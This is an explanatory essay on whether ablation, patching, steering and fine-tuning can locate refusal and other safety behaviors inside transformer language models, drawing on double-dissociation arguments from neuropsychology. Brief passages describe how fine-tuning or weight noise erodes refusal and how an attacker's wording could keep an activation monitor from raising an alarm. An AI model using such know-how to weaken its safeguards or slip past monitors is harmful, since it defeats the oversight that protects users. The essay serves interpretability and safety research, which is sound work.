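# Can selective fine-tuning and ablation show where safety behaviors sit inside a neural network?

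## What it means to say that a behavior sits in one part of a network

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that an automatic training process sets. Developers train most public models to refuse dangerous requests, to answer truthfully, and to keep doing both when a user tries to talk them out of it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside such networks, including which parts produce these behaviors.

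A localization claim says that a named part of the network implements a behavior and that other parts do not. Researchers test such claims by removing, swapping or retraining parts and watching what changes. But "implements" can mean several different things, and an experiment that supports a claim in one sense may provide little evidence about the others.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as two additions:

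h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors as they arrive at the layer. Each of the two modules adds its output to these vectors instead of replacing them. The running total is the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the original token vectors plus everything earlier modules have added (leaving aside a rescaling step). Selective intervention depends on this addition, which lets an experimenter remove one contribution and run the rest of the computation.

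An attention module has several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of their information to the current token's stream. MLPs work within a single token's stream. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a head brings features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together in one token's stream, and an MLP then combines them into a feature for the landmark.

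The MLP expands the vector into a much longer list of numbers and then shrinks it back. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), a search for neurons tied to safety, defines a neuron as one entry in the longer list. In the Llama models and many others, two weight matrices (the gate and up projections) produce these entries, and a third (the down projection) writes the result back into the residual stream.

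A network's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular prompt. An activation vector is a point in a space with many dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across all the numbers, and it may be strongly or weakly present in a given activation vector. Directions matter because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) make the same point about attention heads in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* and argue that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads and layers. A component here means any weight, neuron, head, layer or direction that an experimenter can intervene on, whether or not it is a natural unit of the model's computation.

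### Safety training and the behaviors it aims at

A model first learns to predict text from a very large general collection. Developers then train it for safety by showing it examples of good answers to harmful requests, or by rewarding such answers through reinforcement learning, which changes its weights. Barez and colleagues review arguments that this training often works like a wrapper, suppressing a dangerous capability without removing it. If so, the parts of the network that produce refusals could be fairly small and separable from the rest, which is one reason to think a search for them might succeed.

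Researchers need a way to measure a behavior before they can look for it, and refusal requires at least two measures. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke the company's rules, compared with 97.27% for its predecessor. It also refused 0.08% of benign requests. This second measure, called over-refusal, is necessary because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first. Anthropic reports the same two measures for the later Claude Opus 5 and tests longer conversations separately.

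An ablation study needs a third score, for utility (performance on ordinary tasks unrelated to safety), because a model so badly damaged that it produces gibberish also stops giving harmful answers. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, therefore score harmful compliance, help with cyberattacks, over-refusal and general ability separately, using 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks.

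Honesty is harder to score. A common method is to ask the model factual questions and have a second model grade the answers. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) multiplies the average truthfulness grade by the average informativeness grade, so a model gains little by declining to comment. But this score still measures whether answers are true, so it cannot distinguish a model that answers falsely out of ignorance from one that states what it internally represents as false.

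Robustness is a property of the other behaviors, namely whether they hold under pressure. Testers may apply pressure through prompts and count how often attacks succeed within a fixed number of tries. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put the success rate for sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. Testers may also apply pressure through further training and score refusal before and after.

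### The interventions

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution while the rest of the network runs as usual. The experimenter sets the component's activation to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to the value it took on another prompt. If refusals drop, the model was relying on that component, at least on the prompts tested.

In *activation patching*, the experimenter records a component's activation while the model reads a harmful request, copies it into a run on a matched harmless request, and checks whether the model now refuses. If it does, the copied activation carried information that affects the answer.

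*Steering* adds a chosen vector to the residual stream as the model runs, with a multiplier to set the strength. Researchers often compute the vector by averaging the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, such as those the model refuses and those it answers, and subtracting one average from the other.

*Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset. It changes the weights, whereas steering and patching normally last only as long as the run. An experimenter can freeze some weights and train only the rest.

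An *adapter* is a small addition to a weight matrix that is trained while the original weights stay fixed. The most common type, LoRA, restricts the addition to a low-rank form with few numbers to learn. Researchers can attach adapters to chosen matrices to test whether changes there are enough to produce a behavior.

### Computed, controlled, or changed by training

"Refusal sits in layer 8" may be a claim about computation, that layer 8 produces the refusal when the model refuses. It may be a claim about control, that intervening at layer 8 can cause or prevent refusals. Or it may be a claim about training history, that safety training changed the weights of layer 8. People easily confuse these claims, partly because one would expect all three to hold for the same layer.

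A behavior can depend on several parts of a network in different ways. A hypothetical ten-layer model refuses to explain how to make a poison. In layer 2, several hundred neurons respond weakly to words for toxic substances. Safety training strengthened these neurons' output and changed no other weights. In layer 5, a single attention head, which safety training left unchanged, collects their output and carries it to the end of the prompt, where the answer will begin. By layer 8 the signal lies along one direction in the model's activations, and the last layers turn it into "I can't help with that."

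Suppose three researchers study the model. The first compares the weights before and after safety training and identifies layer 2. The second patches components one at a time between a prompt about poison and a prompt about cake. Patching any single neuron has little effect, but patching the attention head has a large one, so this researcher identifies layer 5. The third adds a steering vector at each layer in turn and finds that it works best at layer 8, where it makes the model refuse even to give the cake recipe, although nothing in layer 2 has responded to a toxic word. All three results are correct, but each researcher would be wrong to call their layer the place where refusal sits.

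Real networks are less tidy than this example, but one study found something close to it. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama models follow formatting instructions, such as writing only in capitals. They copied parts of a model trained to follow instructions into its base model. On the capitals task, copying activations pointed mostly to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed towards neurons in early layers. Steering recovered the behavior best in middle-to-late layers on all six tasks they examined.

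Follow-up tests on the capitals task supported a division of labor between the early neurons and the middle-layer heads. Ablating a few of those heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them alone recovered little of it, while restoring the early neurons recovered much more. This shows that the three answers can differ in a real model for instruction following, but not whether they differ for refusal. The component scores also depend on similarity to a steering vector, and the study kept only tasks where steering worked reliably, so it could have missed a route to the behavior that bypassed the vector.

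Earlier work also found a gap between computation and control. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared the layers where causal tracing, a form of activation patching, located a fact with the layers where editing the weights could change it. Editing success was "essentially unrelated" to the tracing result. The experiments covered simple facts in models of up to 6 billion parameters, small by present standards, but they showed that a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the information.

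Looking for the largest weight changes is the least reliable way to locate a behavior from its training history, though it is the obvious one. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that its safety training altered the gate and up projections most, and deeper layers more than early ones. This pattern may not show where safety sits, because the size of a change depends heavily on the training method. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that safety training with LoRA produced larger updates than full training in most layers. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025), which looks at post-training in general, describes a near-uniform rescaling of each weight matrix, which hardly suggests a single site. A small change may also matter more to the behavior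 than a large one, which may have no effect at all. Transplanting the changed weights, as Sun and colleagues did, at least tests whether they affect the behavior.

### Localization and dedication

Saying that a behavior sits in one part of a network is also ambiguous in a way already known from the study of brain injury. In *Double Dissociation* (2010), the philosopher Davies distinguishes two questions, drawing on a 1955 discussion by the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. The localization question is whether a region is involved in a function while other regions are not. The dedication question is whether the region is involved in that function and in no others.

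Karl Lashley's experiments on rats, which Teuber had in mind, show that a behavior can be localized in one area of the brain without that area being dedicated to it. Injury to one area of the cortex, the area striata, abolished the rats' habit of telling bright from dim, and injury anywhere else did not, which is good evidence that the habit was localized there. But destroying the area striata also abolished the rats' ability to run a maze, as did destroying any other area of equal size.

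The head in layer 5 of the imaginary model could easily be necessary for refusals without being dedicated to them. If it carries the topic of any prompt to the end of the prompt, ablating it would stop refusals and also spoil summaries. Conversely, a neuron might respond only to poison but be one of hundreds that do the same job.

Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score as evidence of whether a component is dedicated to one behavior. It divides the effect of an intervention on the target behavior by the sum of its effects on that behavior and a set of control behaviors. If an ablation lowers refusal by 30 points and lowers summarizing and arithmetic by 5 points each, specificity is 30/40, or 0.75. The score depends on which controls the experimenter includes, so a component can look dedicated because nobody tested the other thing it does. A high score also doesn't establish that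 refusal is localized to that component. To show that, the experimenter must also ablate other parts and find refusal intact. Teuber proposed looking for a double dissociation, in which two injuries produce opposite patterns of impairment.

### What depends on the answer

Once developers have located a mechanism, they can use it for monitoring by training a simple classifier on the model's activations to raise an alarm when, for example, the model is processing a harmful request. In the imaginary model, layer 8 is the best place to steer but would be a bad place to monitor, because a monitor on the direction there detects the coming refusal rather than the harmful request itself. If an attacker finds a wording that stops the layer-5 head from passing on its signal, the layer-8 reading stays low and the monitor raises no alarm, even though the layer-2 neurons have responded to the poison as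 usual.

The other use is to keep safety intact when someone trains the model further, as users of openly released models routinely do. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reviews earlier work that found even small, benign-looking fine-tuning can weaken safety substantially. Results for public models are more mixed. Han and Takahashi measured an average fall of 4.9 points on their safety axis for eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but one of the eight is the base model from before instruction training, and without it the average fall is about 3.1 points. One fine-tune lost 14 points and another gained 6. In a smaller group of Qwen models, safety did not fall on average.

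If refusal had a known location, a developer might freeze those weights and let training change everything else. In the imaginary model, freezing layer 2 would preserve the changes that safety training made, but refusal could still fail because fine-tuning on an unrelated task might repurpose the head in layer 5. To protect refusal, the developer would need to know the whole path that the computation takes, and that path can shift. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ordinary tasks and repeatedly mapped which components each task relied on. The important components moved during training, much more in attention than in MLPs, even on a task that the model already performed with over 85% accuracy. None of these tasks concerned safety, but a developer who freezes the parts behind refusal is assuming that refusal would not move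 in the same way.

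## Designing the comparison with a double dissociation

The simplest way to test whether refusal sits in a component is to remove the component and see whether refusals stop while the model's other abilities survive. If so, the result is a single dissociation, meaning that the intervention damages one behavior and spares another. Psychologists who study brain injury have long distrusted this seemingly good evidence.

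### Why one selective loss is weak evidence

*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) points out that many people can walk normally but can hardly run. Running and walking use the same legs and lungs, but running demands more of them, so it fails first. Davies recounts a similar pattern in Lashley's rats. Losing more than 15% of the cortex disrupted the habit of running a complex maze, while the habit of running a simpler one survived the loss of as much as half.

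Refusal and arithmetic could depend on the same component, with refusal more easily disrupted. Partly disabling that component would then impair refusal while largely sparing arithmetic, which is also what we would expect to see if refusal had its own module. Psychologists call a selective loss of this kind a resource artifact.

Teuber faced this problem in 1955 while writing about the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. Injury there impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. If the same patients can still tell things apart by touch, the temporal lobes may serve vision in particular, but Teuber saw that vision might instead be the more vulnerable ability. To complete a double dissociation, he needed another patient, with an injury somewhere else, who could tell things apart by sight but not by touch.

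Each of the three main observations supports a different conclusion. The temporal-lobe patient's poor vision is evidence that visual discrimination depends on the injured site. The other patient sees well despite damage at a second site, which is evidence that visual discrimination does not depend on that site and so needs only a limited area. That patient's poor touch shows that touch is not simply more resistant to damage than vision.

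### Two patients with opposite memory losses

The best-known use of the argument concerns memory. In the 1960s most psychologists thought that information reached long-term memory by passing through short-term memory. This model could explain the case of HM, a patient who could not commit new events to long-term memory after surgeons removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. He could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, a normal result for short-term memory. On this model, HM had lost whatever long-term memory needs in addition to short-term memory.

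The model could not explain the case of KF, a patient with a severe head injury. When KF heard two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he formed new long-term memories at a normal rate. If everything had to pass through short-term memory, he should have had trouble with both. The psychologist Tim Shallice later recalled telling his colleague Elizabeth Warrington, when she first described the case, that it was "theoretically impossible".

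KF was the stronger evidence against the old model, but HM mattered too. HM's long-term memory failed while his short-term memory survived, which makes it hard to explain KF's case by saying that long-term memory is simply the hardier of two abilities that share one system. Psychologists moved towards a model in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken material. Together, the two patients showed that each kind of memory needs something the other can do without, though the two may still have parts in common.

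### The same table for refusal and utility

If we replace patients with ablated copies of a model, we get a two-by-two table with components in the rows and behaviors in the columns. The figures are invented to illustrate a clean result, and the top row shows the intact model for comparison.

| | Refuses harmful requests | Utility (arithmetic problems solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 95% | 90% |
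| Component A removed | 15% | 89% |
| Component B removed | 94% | 20% |

An experimenter who tests only component A has a single dissociation and can't tell whether A is a refusal component or refusal is just easy to break. The result for component B makes the second explanation much less plausible, because arithmetic breaks instead of refusal.

The row for component B is probably harder to fill, because utility covers almost everything a model does, including many abilities that refusal depends on. An ablation that destroys the ability to understand English will ruin utility, but it will also stop the model from recognizing harmful requests. The experimenter therefore needs a narrow measure of utility, such as arithmetic, that a model could fail while still refusing sensibly. They must also check for over-refusal, since a model that refused to do arithmetic could produce the same row.

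### What the argument assumes

The main assumption needed to infer how an intact system works from an injured one is subtractivity: damage can delete or impair parts of the system but can't add new ones. If an injury created a new mechanism, the patient's behavior would reflect that mechanism rather than the normal mind.

A related assumption is that the surviving parts keep their old arrangement and work as before, as far as the damage allows. A patient can still find a new way of doing an old task, provided it uses parts that were already there. The assumption rules out a wholesale reorganization, after which a map of the patient's functions would no longer describe the undamaged system.

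The argument also assumes universality, meaning that the architecture is the same in all normal subjects. HM and KF were different people, so combining their results makes sense only if their memories worked the same way before their brain damage. Many researchers in the field study patients one at a time instead of averaging over a group, because two people with the same diagnosis may have lost different abilities.

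Davies mentions a further condition that matters a good deal for neural networks. The mechanisms must be separate enough in space for an injury to damage one and miss the other. Two mechanisms could compute quite different things but be spread over the same tissue, or the same weights, so almost any damage would impair both.

### A circuit that gives the wrong answer

Even when damage only takes something away from a system, a double dissociation can point to parts that do not exist. Chater and Ganis showed this with an electronic circuit whose structure they knew completely. The circuit was a type of flip-flop, the device that stores one bit in a computer's memory, and had seven logic gates (two AND, two OR and three NOT).

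The circuit receives a stream of two letters, a and b, and can do two tasks, depending on a control signal. When the signal is on, the circuit does repetition, outputting each letter as it arrives. When the signal is off, it does rehearsal, in which it blocks new input and keeps outputting the letter that was present when the signal turned off.

Chater and Ganis cut each wire in turn and damaged the gates in several ways, for example by fixing a gate's output at 0 or 1. Of 30 lesions, 5 abolished only repetition, 9 abolished only rehearsal, and 16 abolished both. A psychologist who saw only these results would probably draw one box for repetition, one for rehearsal, and a decision box that chooses between them. Damage to either of the first two would explain the selective losses, and damage to the decision box would explain many of the cases where both tasks failed. This would leave only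 a few oddities unexplained, such as an output that flips endlessly between a and b.

No group of gates is dedicated to repetition or to rehearsal, so this diagram is wrong, although it is a reasonable inference. If the circuit has larger parts at all, they are a stage that admits or blocks the input, followed by a stage that stores a letter and outputs it. Both tasks use both stages, so under this description damage to either stage should impair both tasks. The double dissociation therefore counts as evidence against the description closest to the truth.

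In all five cases of lost repetition, the output stays on b after the first b arrives. The circuit can still take in and hold a letter, which is all that rehearsal requires, but it can't switch back to a. Repetition fails because it requires switching in both directions, not because it has its own mechanism.

The circuit also shows that the effect of damage depends on its kind as well as its severity. An AND gate can fail in many ways, and Chater and Ganis found that equally severe lesions, measured by how many of a gate's responses remained correct, had very different effects on the two tasks. Ablating a component by setting it to zero is likewise only one way to damage it.

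Still, a circuit of seven gates is a harsh test because it has almost no redundancy, so losing any one wire can break it. The result may not carry over to a system with billions of weights.

### Shared machinery and continuous maps

Size alone does not remove the difficulty. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, gives an example from digestion. People digest prawns and peanuts with the same system, apart from some small chemical differences. Chater imagines someone who knows no anatomy and studies digestion through its failures. One patient is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another has the reverse pattern. This perfect double dissociation wrongly suggests that each food has its own digestive system.

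More generally, two tasks can share nearly all their machinery and still show an arbitrarily extreme double dissociation, provided each needs one tiny part that the other does not. Chater adds that these parts need not be exclusive to their tasks, because the same pattern can arise if both tasks use both parts to different degrees, or if only one task has a backup when a part fails.

In the allergy example, the method finds two real differences between the tasks but gets their size wrong, so I would not call it a complete failure. That error matters for refusal, which shares the work of reading the prompt and composing a reply with every other behavior. An ablation that removes only refusal may have disabled a small part that refusal needs, while most of what produces a refusal happens elsewhere.

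Shallice's example from vision poses a harder problem, because the double dissociation occurs within a single system. A patient with a small blind spot may see perfectly 9 degrees from the center of gaze but not at 15 degrees, and another patient may have the reverse. Both positions belong to one continuous map of cells, which is damaged in a different place in each patient. A language model could show the same pattern if one ablation stopped it refusing questions about poisons and another stopped it refusing questions about malware. The model might have two refusal mechanisms, or it might have one that covers a range of topics, with each ablation damaging a different part of it.

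### Small and large trained networks

Psychologists have tested the argument on trained neural networks since the late 1970s. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with 16 hidden units (the units between input and output) to copy a string of eight bits. If the first four bits were all the same, the network had to flip the last three instead of copying them. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the copying rule and 32 were exceptions. They then damaged the network and counted the errors.

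| Damage | Errors on rule patterns | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| All weights rescaled | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Another hidden unit removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One input connection cut | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Another input connection cut | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The two cuts form a double dissociation in one small network with no built-in modules. But the network had only twice as many hidden units as the task required, and a few units and connections very strongly influenced the output. Bullinaria and Chater noted that these influential units performed no identifiable function on their own.

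Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, reports that when he and Chater scaled their networks up, the double dissociations became single ones, in which damage impaired the exceptions but spared the rule. This happens because patterns that follow a rule push the weights in the same direction during training, so the network answers them with a wider margin than it does exceptions. Damage spread over many units shrinks both margins, so the exceptions fail first.

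Bullinaria also measured how much each connection contributed to an output unit's total input. With 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the total, so removing one could change the output drastically, but very few were that large with 100 hidden units. He concluded that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before the results of lesioning it can be trusted. This gives Teuber's argument some support, since it suggests that a large network without specialized parts will seldom produce a double dissociation.

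Random damage to a single network can still occasionally produce a double dissociation, however. Davies describes an experiment in which Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow trained one network to produce English plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. By their strictest standard, 126 copies kept the regular past tenses and lost the irregular ones, while one copy did the opposite.

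Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, found opposite deficits more often, in a network that linked the spelling of 80 words directly to their meanings. They made 100 damaged copies from 10 trained networks. Random damage to the connections between spelling and meaning left most copies worse at abstract words, but at every level of damage some were worse at concrete words. But they used a much looser standard, counting any copy with a larger error on one kind of word, even if it did badly on both. When the two errors are close, random damage will often make one larger than the other.

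### A best explanation, not a proof

Teuber wrote that a double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof", but the counterexamples show that it can't provide such proof. Davies replies that hardly anyone in the field relied on it for that. In his view, researchers infer separate mechanisms because these best explain the data, as scientists do in other fields, and the counterexamples are useful because they add rival explanations to consider.

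He puts the point in terms of probability. Let T₂ be the theory that two tasks have separate routes, T₁ the theory that they share one, and DD the observation of a double dissociation. Bayes' theorem then gives:

Pr(T₂ | DD) / Pr(T₁ | DD) = [Pr(DD | T₂) / Pr(DD | T₁)] × [Pr(T₂) / Pr(T₁)]

The last ratio compares how plausible the theories were before the observation, and the ratio before it measures how much the observation should shift our belief between them. In Plunkett and Bandelow's single-route network, the chance that two damaged copies picked at random would form a double dissociation was about 1.3 in a million. If a network with two routes produced double dissociations more often, finding one would favor two routes, although strong earlier evidence for a single route could still outweigh it.

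This calculation assumes that the pair of lesions is picked at random. Someone who searches thousands of lesions for the best pair may well find a double dissociation even in a single-route network, as Plunkett and Bandelow did. A researcher who scans every attention head in a model runs the same risk, and should check how often random ablations of the same size produce the same pattern.

Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, is more pessimistic. He asked whether any method could eventually identify the right architecture from patterns of lost and spared abilities. If damage always removes a part completely, and every ability needs all of its pathways, a method often can, though some architectures remain indistinguishable. But if partial damage can remove a demanding ability and leave an easier one, even very simple architectures become impossible to tell apart.

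Glymour's illustration has two modules, both of which the system needs for naming rectangles and for naming ovals. Ovals demand more from the first module, and rectangles demand more from the second. Mild damage to the first module therefore leaves the system able to name rectangles but not ovals, and mild damage to the second does the reverse. Glymour concludes that researchers need strong prior knowledge of which abilities demand more from each module. Davies accepts that lesion data alone may not reveal the architecture, and asks only that the data favor one existing theory over another. That seems right, but it means researchers should state which rival explanation an ablation study is meant to count against.

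### What is easier in an artificial network

Unlike researchers who work with patients, those who work with language models can remove exactly one attention head, put it back, and remove a different one from an identical copy. No two natural brain injuries match that precisely. Researchers can also test a model thoroughly before removing anything, whereas nobody tested HM's memory as thoroughly before his operation as after it.

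Identical copies of a model have their routes in the same places, so universality holds at least within that model. Davies shows why this matters with made-up probabilities, under which a double dissociation favors two routes over one by a factor of 25.5. Learning that the two injuries were in different places raises the factor to 50.5, but only if both patients have their routes in the same places. If the routes are just as likely to have swapped places, the factor stays at 25.5. Models from separate training runs may have their routes in different places, so a table filled in for one model does not automatically apply to another.

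Finding the right lesion remains difficult. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units that does arithmetic, with 100 units for long multiplication, 100 for long division and 200 for everything else. A random lesion of any size would almost never hit one group and miss the other, and there are far too many possible lesions to try them all. The right lesion may be easier to find in brains, because neurons with a common function often lie close together and a single injury can remove many of them.

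Exact ablation also does not guarantee that the rest of the network will work as before. The weights stay fixed, but later components receive different inputs and may partly compensate for the loss. Further training makes the results even harder to interpret. In Bullinaria and Chater's small networks, retraining after damage could create, destroy or reverse a dissociation, and in networks with spare units it completely removed the effects of the damage.

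The greatest advantage may be that researchers can look inside the network to check what the lesions seemed to show. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, did this with a network of nine hidden units that judged four kinds of logical argument. Removing one unit caused errors only on "if … then" arguments, and removing another caused errors only on "not both … and" arguments. When the researchers examined what the units responded to, they found that the second responded only to "not both … and" arguments, but the first responded to both kinds, even though removing it did no visible harm to the "not both … and" arguments. The lesions alone would have wrongly suggested that each unit handled one kind.

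## Telling a separate location from a difference in fragility

Removing weights from a model can weaken its refusals while its scores on standard ability tests hold steady. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) take earlier findings of this kind, including pruning experiments by Wei and colleagues, to suggest that safety may rely on "sparse or fragile internal mechanisms". If refusal depends on a few weights, there is a location to find, but if it is merely fragile, it may use the same weights as everything else and fail first when weights are removed. A double dissociation is supposed to rule out the second possibility, but whether it does depends on which scores the researcher compares.

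### Performance-resource curves

In *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, Shallice (1991) lists resource differences among tasks as one of the artifacts that can mislead researchers studying brain injury. In his analysis, as Davies sets it out, a component supplies some resource, and damage to the component reduces the amount available. A performance-resource curve plots how well the system does a task against the amount of resource left. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls as the resource grows, so two tasks can depend on the same component and have very different curves.

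The curves do differ in language models. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of four open chat models. The models kept refusing harmful requests until the noise reached a certain level, and then their refusals dropped sharply. Their general ability declined gradually from the start. The noise affected every layer, so the difference can't have come from damaging the location of refusal and missing that of general ability, or the reverse.

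Ordinary abilities also differ in how well they survive pruning. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) studied ten models and found that reasoning scores declined gradually as more weights were removed, while question answering collapsed in almost every model once pruning passed 40–50%.

### Two patterns that look alike

Davies distinguishes two patterns, both of which people call a double dissociation:

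- **DD1:** lesion A leaves the model better at task 1 than at task 2, and lesion B leaves it better at task 2 than at task 1.
- **DD2:** the model with lesion A does better at task 1 than the model with lesion B, and the model with lesion B does better at task 2.

In a table with a row for each lesion and a column for each task, DD1 compares scores within a row and DD2 compares scores within a column.

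A single component can produce DD1. In this invented example, refusal declines in proportion to the resource, while utility withstands moderate damage and then collapses.

| | Shared resource left | Utility | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion A | 60% | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Lesion B | 20% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Lesion B is a larger lesion of the same component as lesion A. The columns show this, because both behaviors are better preserved after lesion A than after lesion B. If we compare results only along the rows, lesion A seems to have damaged refusal and lesion B seems to have damaged utility.

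One component cannot produce DD2. Let U(r) be utility and R(r) be refusal when an amount r of the resource is left, and suppose that neither ever falls as r grows. Of any two lesions, one leaves at least as much resource as the other. Call it A, so that r_A ≥ r_B. Then:

U(r_A) ≥ U(r_B) and R(r_A) ≥ R(r_B)

Lesion B does not beat lesion A on either behavior, whereas DD2 requires each lesion to win on one.

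Scores are noisy, so the differences down the columns must be too large to be due to chance. Davies warns that two patients can each have one normal and one impaired score, in opposite patterns, without differing significantly from each other on both tasks. Damage to a single system could still explain such a pair.

DD2 compares two lesions on the same questions, so it also avoids comparing scores on different scales. In the example, saying that 0.20 on refusal is better than 0.10 on utility means little, because an easier set of utility questions could reverse the order.

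### When damage raises a score

The proof fails if damage can improve a score, and damage can easily raise a refusal rate. The model may refuse more often, or a scoring program may mistake its broken output for refusal. If refusals rise and arithmetic declines as the resource shrinks, a model with a light lesion scores higher on arithmetic and one with a heavy lesion scores higher on refusal, so lesions to a single component can produce DD2.

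Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed looking instead for a reversed association, defined as any nonmonotonic relation between two tasks. To look for one, a researcher can plot each lesion as a point, with the arithmetic score on one axis and the refusal score on the other. Allen and Cocchini call such a graph a performance/performance curve. It is useful because it requires only the two scores, and the resource cannot be observed directly.

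If both scores depend on a single component, and each moves in only one direction as that component's resources shrink, a plot of one score against the other either rises throughout or falls throughout. In a reversed association, the plot rises in some places and falls in others, because the scores change in the same direction between some pairs of lesions and in opposite directions between others. Three lesions can be enough to show this pattern.

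In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij worked out what a reversed association excludes by comparing a single-process model with six two-process models. The six differ in whether the tasks share neither process, one or both, and in whether the processes are independent or dependent. Two processes are dependent if the level of one determines the level of the other. A monotonic relation is one that never changes direction.

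| What the researcher assumes | What a reversed association excludes |
|---|---|
| At most one task's score is monotonic in the processes it uses | Nothing |
| Both tasks' scores are monotonic | A single process |
| Any dependence between the processes is monotonic too | A single process, and two dependent processes that each serve one task |
| All these relations also run in the same direction | A single process, and any two dependent processes |

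Dunn and Kirsner claimed that only independent processes could produce a reversed association, but Kadlec and van Rooij found a counterexample. Suppose the score on task A is the sum of two processes, p₁ + p₂, and the score on task B is p₁ alone. Suppose also that the second process falls as the first rises, with p₂ = −p₁². The score on task A is then p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. As p₁ goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, the score on task B rises steadily, while the score on task A goes from 0.16 to 0.25 and back to 0.16. This is a reversed association, even though the processes are dependent and every relation in the model is monotonic. Something similar could happen in a network if weakening one component made another more active.

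None of the assumptions in the table rules out two independent processes that both tasks share, and for a localization claim this omission matters more than any entry in the table.

### Two shared components with opposite demands

Davies points out that two tasks can show a double dissociation even if they share the same two components, as long as each task needs more of a different one. In the invented figures below, refusal needs nearly all of component M₁ but only half of M₂, while arithmetic needs only half of M₁ but nearly all of M₂.

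| | Arithmetic | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Half of M₁ removed | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Half of M₂ removed | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| All of M₁ removed | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All of M₂ removed | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A researcher who removed half of each component would find a clear DD2 and might report that refusal and arithmetic have separate locations. But removing all of either component would show that both behaviors need it.

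Even removing a component completely can mislead if one task has a backup. Chater imagines someone with an injured right hand, who can still pick fruit with the left but can't write with it. The injury makes it look as if only writing depends on the right hand, though the person normally uses it for both tasks.

### Lesion size, ceilings and difficulty

Because the result can depend so heavily on how much an experimenter removes, a study should measure both behaviors at several lesion sizes and plot the curves. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) did this for language, removing increasingly large shares of two models to imitate aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. Scores on a clinical test fell steadily as the lesions grew. When a behavior collapses at a threshold, as refusal did in Peng and colleagues' models, researchers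 learn very little from a single lesion size. A lesion just below the threshold makes refusal look robust, and a slightly larger one makes it look as if the experimenter has found refusal's location.

A ceiling effect hides damage because the score starts so high that the model can lose much of its safety margin before the score drops. Before Peng and colleagues added noise, attacks succeeded on only 0.19% to 2.5% of 520 harmful requests across the four models. The models looked about equally safe, but they differed in how much noise they could withstand. A floor effect occurs when a score is already so low that further damage can't reduce it.

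Sorting the prompts beforehand helps, because a prompt that the intact model already answers cannot show a loss of refusal, and including many such prompts dilutes the effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) divides prompts into four pools, by whether a prompt should be refused and whether the intact model refuses it.

It also makes sense to choose a comparison task on which the intact model scores about as well as it does on refusal, though equal scores do not guarantee equal fragility. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found that a model's original accuracy can hide how vulnerable a problem is to pruning, and examined response length as another sign of difficulty. Harder tasks do not always lose more accuracy. On one dataset in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026), heavy pruning generally reduced accuracy more on simple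 and medium requests than on complex ones. This might be a floor effect, if accuracy on the complex requests had less room to fall.

Another option is to vary difficulty within one task. *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) did this by changing how much data a model had for learning the task. A safety researcher could compare easy and hard arithmetic. If a lesion impairs these two to different degrees, and the gap is as large as the one between arithmetic and refusal, difficulty alone may explain the result.

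### Random lesions of equal size

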